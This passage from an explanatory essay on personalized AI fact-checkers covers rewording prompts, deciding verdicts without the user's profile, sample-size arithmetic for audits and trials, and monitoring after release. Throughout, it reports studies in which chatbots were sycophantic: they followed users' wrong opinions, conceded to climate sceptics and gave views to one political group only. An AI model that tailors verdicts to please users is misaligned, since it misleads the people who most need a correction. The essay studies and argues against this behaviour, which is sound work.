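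| A separate model rewords it, and the answering model sees only the question | −0.55 |

The last version, which is the first step of the rancher's pipeline, worked best. This fits the self-blinding results, since removing the assertion helped more than asking the model to work around it. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, less than the plain instruction did.

The topics had no clear right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong verdicts rewording would prevent. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions with short, checkable answers. Their results show that phrasing a prompt as a question isn't enough to prevent sycophancy. Every prompt asked a question, but most also contained someone's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X. What do you think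 the answer is?"

All 14 models followed these opinions to some extent. The most harmful phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell to 28%, 29 percentage points lower than with no opinion. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the area lowered accuracy by 16 points. So a rewriting step has to remove the assertion, the suggested answer, and the appeal to a shared view. For example, "How long does a wind turbine take to repay the energy used to build it?" is safer than "We all know turbines never repay their energy, don't we?"

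This is also something users can do for themselves, although someone who is sure of a claim is unlikely to phrase it neutrally.

### Sources and controls that the user can see

Sources help a user notice a wrong or incomplete verdict. In the two-step design, the system chooses the sources before it sees the user's profile. The delivery step can change which one comes first, but it can't drop the study that supports the verdict just because the rancher might dislike it.

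A link doesn't guarantee a fair answer. The turbine post used half of a passage from a real essay, so a citation to that essay would have looked credible but helped only readers who clicked on it and found the other half. Most of Grok's fact-checks on X don't include a link.

A chatbot could also show users which personal details it used. The rancher might see "This explanation used: cattle rancher, opposes local wind farm" next to the correction, with buttons to delete either detail or read the generic version. He could then compare the two versions to see whether the verdict changed.

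Bensal and colleagues' simulations give some reason to think that correcting the stored information would help. When the simulated user accepted the chatbot's correction and took back the mistaken belief, later sycophancy on the moral questions was 6.9% with the memory system Mem0, compared with 42.1% when the user hadn't backed down. But correcting the information depends on people knowing that they were wrong. Users who are happy with a flattering answer have little reason to open a settings menu, and people in experiments often found such answers objective. The safer default is to keep the profile out of the verdict and let people choose how much it affects the delivery.

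### When a verdict should change

The most serious objection to deciding the verdict first is that it may be wrong. If the user can't influence it after that, a wrong verdict will stand, and the delivery step will make it as convincing as possible.

Users' opinions contain useful information. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, correct opinions raised the accuracy of every model. Bensal and colleagues found that when a model was wrong at first and the memory contained the right belief, it switched to the right answer 38 to 43% of the time on science questions and 72 to 87% on moral ones. Blinding removes this help, and larger models don't automatically make up for the loss. They were better at keeping a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one, but no better at finding the right answer when their own first answer was wrong.

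The system can keep much of this benefit by treating a user's objection as a reason to look again. What should count in that second look is how much more likely the new information would be if the claim were true:

odds after = odds before × P(information if the claim is true) / P(information if the claim is false)

Suppose the fact-checker gives the turbine claim a 2% chance of being true. A rancher who opposes a wind farm might have a 60% chance of believing the claim if it were true and a 50% chance if it were false. Learning that he believes it would then raise the estimate only to 2.4%. His repeating it more angrily would add almost nothing, because he would probably do that whether or not it were true. But a careful new study whose result was 20 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false would raise the estimate from 2% to 29%, which is a good reason to reopen the question.

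Models don't weigh things this way by default. In the study by Seo and colleagues, a user's claim of expertise, which could at least be relevant, made almost no difference, while the word "we" had a very large effect.

The rancher's reply should go through the first step again. If he writes, "You clearly don't care about people like me", a model removes the identity and the pressure, which leaves nothing to check, so the verdict stands. The reply written in the delivery step can still be kind. If he links to a study, the blind copy receives the study and checks its source and methods. If he names a different answer without evidence, the copy can search for evidence on that answer without being told who suggested it. The record lists the evidence already considered, so sending the same link again doesn't reopen the verdict.

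Some replies mix the two. Suppose he says, "I've worked this land for forty years and the wind hardly blows." His experience doesn't change how turbines perform in general, but he may know something about this site that the chatbot doesn't. The chatbot should look for wind measurements and treat his reply as a new claim that the planned wind farm won't generate as much energy as it takes to build because the site has too little wind. It might rate the post "false" and the local claim "unverifiable" until somebody produces the data.

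A team can test whether its system follows this rule by submitting the same study under two profiles, the rancher's and a wind company engineer's. The study should have the same effect on the verdict both times. If the study holds up and changes the verdict, everyone who asks about the claim should get the new verdict, including people who would have preferred the old one.

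## How to tell whether personalization leaves people better informed

Personalization can make a fact-checker's corrections more convincing, but it can also make the fact-checker wrong more often. None of the studies so far measured both effects in the same system, but figures from different studies allow a rough calculation of how the two compare.

### A break-even calculation

In the experiments by He and colleagues, a correct verdict on a false headline lowered trust in it by 0.78 on a five-point scale, and a wrong verdict raised trust by 0.45. If a chatbot is right about a share a of false headlines, its average benefit per headline is

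benefit = a × 0.78 − (1 − a) × 0.45

At 90% accuracy, the benefit is 0.657. If the profile lowers the chatbot's accuracy by 7 percentage points, the benefit falls to 0.571. Its corrections would then have to be about 15% more persuasive to make up the loss (0.657 / 0.571 = 1.15).

Personalization probably doesn't add much. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points from it, about 5% of the 8.34 points their models achieved with the basic instruction. A 5% gain makes up for only about 2.5 points of lost accuracy.

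| Accuracy lost because of the profile | Benefit with 5% more persuasion | Change from no personalization (0.657) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.690 | +0.033 |
| 2.5 points | 0.658 | about even |
| 5.15 points | 0.623 | −0.034 |
| 7 points | 0.599 | −0.058 |

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. The trust figures come from Americans reading headlines, the persuasion gain from Britons discussing political opinions, and the drift figure from invented users. The calculation also assumes that tailoring makes right and wrong verdicts more persuasive by the same percentage.

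The 7-point figure is the weakest because it measures how much more often models agreed inappropriately with messages written to invite agreement, which is not the same as giving a wrong verdict. The 5.15-point figure for factual claims has the same problem. If the profile doesn't affect the verdict, the first row applies and personalization helps, though a gain of 0.033 on a five-point scale is tiny.

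The harm from losing a "False" verdict also depends on what replaces it. In the study with assigned chatbots, "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49. If all of the lost accuracy came from "False" turning into "Unverifiable", each failure would weaken the correction by 0.29 instead of 1.23, and a persuasion gain of about 3% would offset the full 7-point loss in accuracy. But those verdicts were clearly labeled, and a softened answer like the rancher's could weaken the correction by much more than 0.29.

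Mistakes about true headlines do more harm. A correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by 0.93 and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96, so at 90% accuracy, a 5% gain in persuasion offsets a loss of less than 2 percentage points in accuracy.

However, a profile doesn't always lower a chatbot's average accuracy. An agreeable chatbot will be more accurate with users whose beliefs are correct and less accurate with users who are mistaken, so its average might not change even though it has become worse for the people who need a fact-checker.

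A team with its own fact-checker can replace these borrowed numbers with direct measurements. It can audit the model to find how much the profile reduces accuracy, then run a trial with people to test how much more persuasive the profile makes it.

### Auditing the model

The audit needs claims with settled answers, about half of them true, and two user profiles for each claim that could bias the system's answer in opposite directions. For claims about turbines, these could be the rancher and an engineer at a wind company. Because the system's answers vary, it responds to every claim several times with each profile and several times with no profile.

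Suppose the system is checking the true claim that a turbine on a very poor site may never repay its energy. It puts the probability that the claim is true at 92% with no profile, 95% for the rancher and 70% for the engineer. The rancher's profile does no harm here, but the engineer's makes the system doubt something true. An audit that used only false claims, or only opponents of wind power, would miss this. The pull of the profiles can be summarised as

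pull = mean over claims of [P(true) for the user who favours the claim − P(true) for the user who opposes it]

which is 25 points in this example. The no-profile answer is still necessary, because a system that hedged equally with everyone who had a profile would show no pull at all.

Each answer then needs four scores:

- **Verdict:** does the label match the settled answer?
- **Confidence:** how sure would a reader be after reading the answer, compared with the no-profile version?
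- **Omitted evidence:** which essential facts are missing? The team has to list these before any model answers. For the turbine claim, they would include the payback time on an ordinary site.
- **Wrongful pushback:** does the answer dispute or play down a true claim?

A judge needs both the evidence and the answer to assign the third score. Fu and colleagues gave their three judge models the original news item with each comment, and counted an omission when at least two judges flagged it.

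Refusals should count as results too, because a fact-checker that tells the engineer "false" and tells the rancher that it can't comment is treating them differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the user revealed a view through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. In the rest, the user went straight to the question. On whether abortion should be legal, Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own view to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else. Discarding refusals as missing data would have hidden that difference.

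In the same audit, Timoneda set a right answer in advance for two topics, climate change and the moral status of Nazism. Encouragingly for fact-checking, five of the six systems held to that answer whoever was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. These are only two topics, and very well-known ones, so a fact-checking team should also test obscure claims that its model is less confident about.

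Models can do most of the scoring, but people should check a sample. Timoneda's two judge models rated answers on an 11-point scale, and their ratings correlated more closely with each other (0.92) than with a human coder's (0.74). Two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

A prompt without a profile may not be neutral, because a model may guess who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) checked this by introducing the user as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a survey. Across six models, these introductions changed the answers only slightly, and much less than a partisan cue did. Auditors can easily check their no-profile baseline by adding one or two such users.

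The number of claims matters more than the number of answers, since a hundred answers about one claim say little about other claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, keeping all the models' answers to each question together. For a yes-or-no score such as a correct verdict, the number of claims needed is roughly

claims = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of verdicts that change) / (net drift)²

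If a profile changes 10% of verdicts, a test needs about 1,250 claims to reliably detect a net drift of 2.5 points, the break-even figure for false headlines. Finding that many claims with settled answers takes work, but fact-checking archives contain far more, and running them through a model costs little.

### A trial with four groups

An audit can't show what people believe afterwards. For that, a team would need to assign people at random to four groups:

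1. No correction. These people talk to the same chatbot about something unrelated.
2. A generic correction.
3. A tailored correction with a fixed verdict, which the system reaches before it sees the profile.
4. A tailored correction with a free verdict, where the system sees the profile from the start.

The difference between the second and third groups is the benefit of tailored delivery, and the difference between the third and fourth is the effect of letting the profile influence the verdict. Comparing the fourth with the second shows whether an ordinary personalized chatbot does better than one that has no information about its users. The same model should write all the corrections from the same sources and at similar length, or the trial may measure the quality of the writing instead.

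The election study by Proma and colleagues lacked the second group. All participants should rate both true and false claims before and after, so that researchers can calculate the change in truth discernment. Researchers should also report results separately for people who started out wrong, because an overall average can hide what happens to the people a correction is meant for. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the model's position.

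On most claims, the third and fourth groups would see the same verdict, which makes the effect of drift hard to detect. The trial should therefore include extra claims on which the audit found drift, then weight the results by how common such claims are in real use. The experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) also showed people mistakes on purpose, giving participants both correct and incorrect AI verdicts, each with either high or low stated certainty. The team would have to choose claims on which a mistaken belief would do no harm for a few weeks, and tell everyone the right answers at the end.

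### Measuring again after weeks

Gains measured straight after a correction can shrink quickly. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot on Americans who judged claims about health, politics and international relations. One group got a verdict with supporting evidence, another explored the evidence with the chatbot's help, and a control group read unrelated news. Among people who came back ten days later, those given a verdict had originally judged 85.2% of the claims correctly, compared with 58.2% in the control group, a lead of 27 percentage points. At the follow-up, they judged 57.5% of the same claims correctly, compared with 49.3% in the control group, a lead of 8 points.

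The follow-up also included five new claims, which people judged without the chatbot. Both chatbot groups did about as well as the control group, at around 60%, so using the chatbot hadn't taught them to check claims themselves. A fourth group, which had originally checked claims by searching on its own, got 77.1% right. However, the researchers recruited that group later rather than randomly assigning it, and only 45.8% of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may already have been better at the task.

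Reliance on a chatbot might make people worse at judging claims on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. A persuasive chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but in week four their unaided accuracy on new items after these sessions was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small, and because it compared people with their own earlier scores, boredom with the task could explain some of the decline.

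A follow-up should test the corrected claims and new ones separately. The control group needs to see the corrected claims as often as the other groups do, because repetition alone makes a claim seem truer.

Studies should report dropout for each group, because losing different kinds of people from each can create a difference or hide one. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared personalized AI dialogues with reading a textbook. After two months, 11.2% of the dialogue group had left, compared with 8.0% of the textbook group and 20.0% of a group that had chatted with the AI about something neutral. Those who left had started with beliefs about as strong as those who stayed, which is reassuring. Researchers can also assume that people who left hadn't changed their minds and check whether the result still holds. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for people who dropped out before giving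 a final rating, and their main findings held.

### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. With an SD of 25 on a 0 to 100 scale and a difference of 0.43 points, that comes to about 53,000 people per group, or 212,000 for all four. Churina and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour for sessions that typically lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, the payments alone would cost about half a million dollars.

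Asking people for their ratings beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then account for where each person started. If r is the correlation between the ratings before and after, the trial needs only (1 − r²) times as many people. That's about 27,000 per group with a correlation of 0.7, and about 10,000 with 0.9. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* warns that subtracting the first rating from the second improves precision only when the first strongly predicts the second. If the ratings vary equally before and after, subtraction makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is below 0.5. Adjusting for the first rating in a regression avoids this problem.

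Researchers used to worry that people who had just given a rating would stick to it to seem consistent, which would hide the effect of a correction. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) compared designs that measure people's views once with designs that measure them repeatedly, and found little or no such bias across six studies. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a partial replication with 13,163 American adults, concluded that repeated measurement is better for most survey experiments.

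These numbers are a good reason to distrust small studies that report a clear benefit from personalization. If the true gain is 0.43 points, a trial with 500 people in each group and no ratings beforehand has only about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result. To be significant, the measured difference would have to be at least 3.1 points, seven times the true gain. More than a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction. If journals and news reports favour significant findings, readers will mostly hear about exaggerated effects.

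Tailoring may work better for factual corrections than it did for political opinions, especially when it answers a person's own reasons. A trial with about 1,100 people per group could detect a gain of 3 points, again without using earlier ratings. A team could reasonably decide that a smaller gain isn't worth the loss of privacy and the risk to the verdict, and plan its trial around 3 points. Finding no gain in such a trial would make a large benefit unlikely, though it wouldn't prove that personalization has no effect.

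Lasting gains are even harder to detect. A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the 0.43-point gain from personalization faded at the same rate, it would shrink to about 0.17 points, and detecting it without earlier ratings would take around 340,000 people per group. Because auditing 1,250 claims is much more realistic than running a trial that large, a team will usually know much more precisely how personalization affects its verdicts than how it affects its users' beliefs.

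### Monitoring after release

An audit covers one version of a system, and the next version may behave differently. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. The average position hardly moved, so a single score for political bias would not have shown the change. A fact-checking team should rerun its audit whenever the model, the instructions, the memory system or the list of sources changes. It also needs to add new claims regularly, because the old ones, with their answers, may be in the training data of later models.

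Tests of the model alone can miss problems in the finished product, which also has stored memories, hidden instructions and filters. Test accounts on the live service can help catch these problems. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit with 1,120 accounts run by AI agents and based on 14 invented people. Each altered account differed from its original in one demographic detail, such as age, but kept the same politics and behaviour. If an altered account and its original get different results, that detail is the likely reason. To test a fact-checker, the accounts could build up a history over several weeks and then all ask about the same claims on the same day.

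Real questions are worth checking too, since people don't write like test accounts. With users' permission, the system could get a blind verdict on each question in a small random sample, and the team could review every case where it differs from the verdict the user received. Some differences will be legitimate, such as when the user supplied evidence that the blind copy didn't get. The rest give a running estimate of verdict drift in actual use, which no published study has yet provided for a fact-checker.

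It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a response. For example, if a team's break-even point is 2.5 points of lost accuracy, it could switch to generic corrections whenever drift exceeds that figure, and then investigate. It should set a similar limit for wrongful pushback.

### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

User ratings are the easiest thing to monitor, but people in several experiments gave higher ratings to chatbots that misled or flattered them. People can also feel informed when they are not. In the election study, participants who had the personalized bot were more likely than the control group to say they felt better informed. Their beliefs had become more accurate, but people who had received confident wrong answers might well have said the same.

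Methods that work can also get low ratings. In the study by Churina and colleagues, all but one batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4 out of 5. The exception was the follow-up for people who had searched on their own, which averaged 3.5 even though this group was the most accurate. Those 63 ratings were for a session in which people had to judge five unfamiliar claims without help, not for a fact-checking tool, but they still suggest that people may not enjoy the kind of effort that goes with good judgment.

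Ratings are useful for questions that users can answer, such as whether an explanation was clear or too long. For overall satisfaction, the team should compare users' ratings after the chatbot confirms their claim with their ratings after it corrects them. If accurate, clearly written corrections still score much lower, choosing the version with the highest average rating will favour a chatbot that corrects people less.
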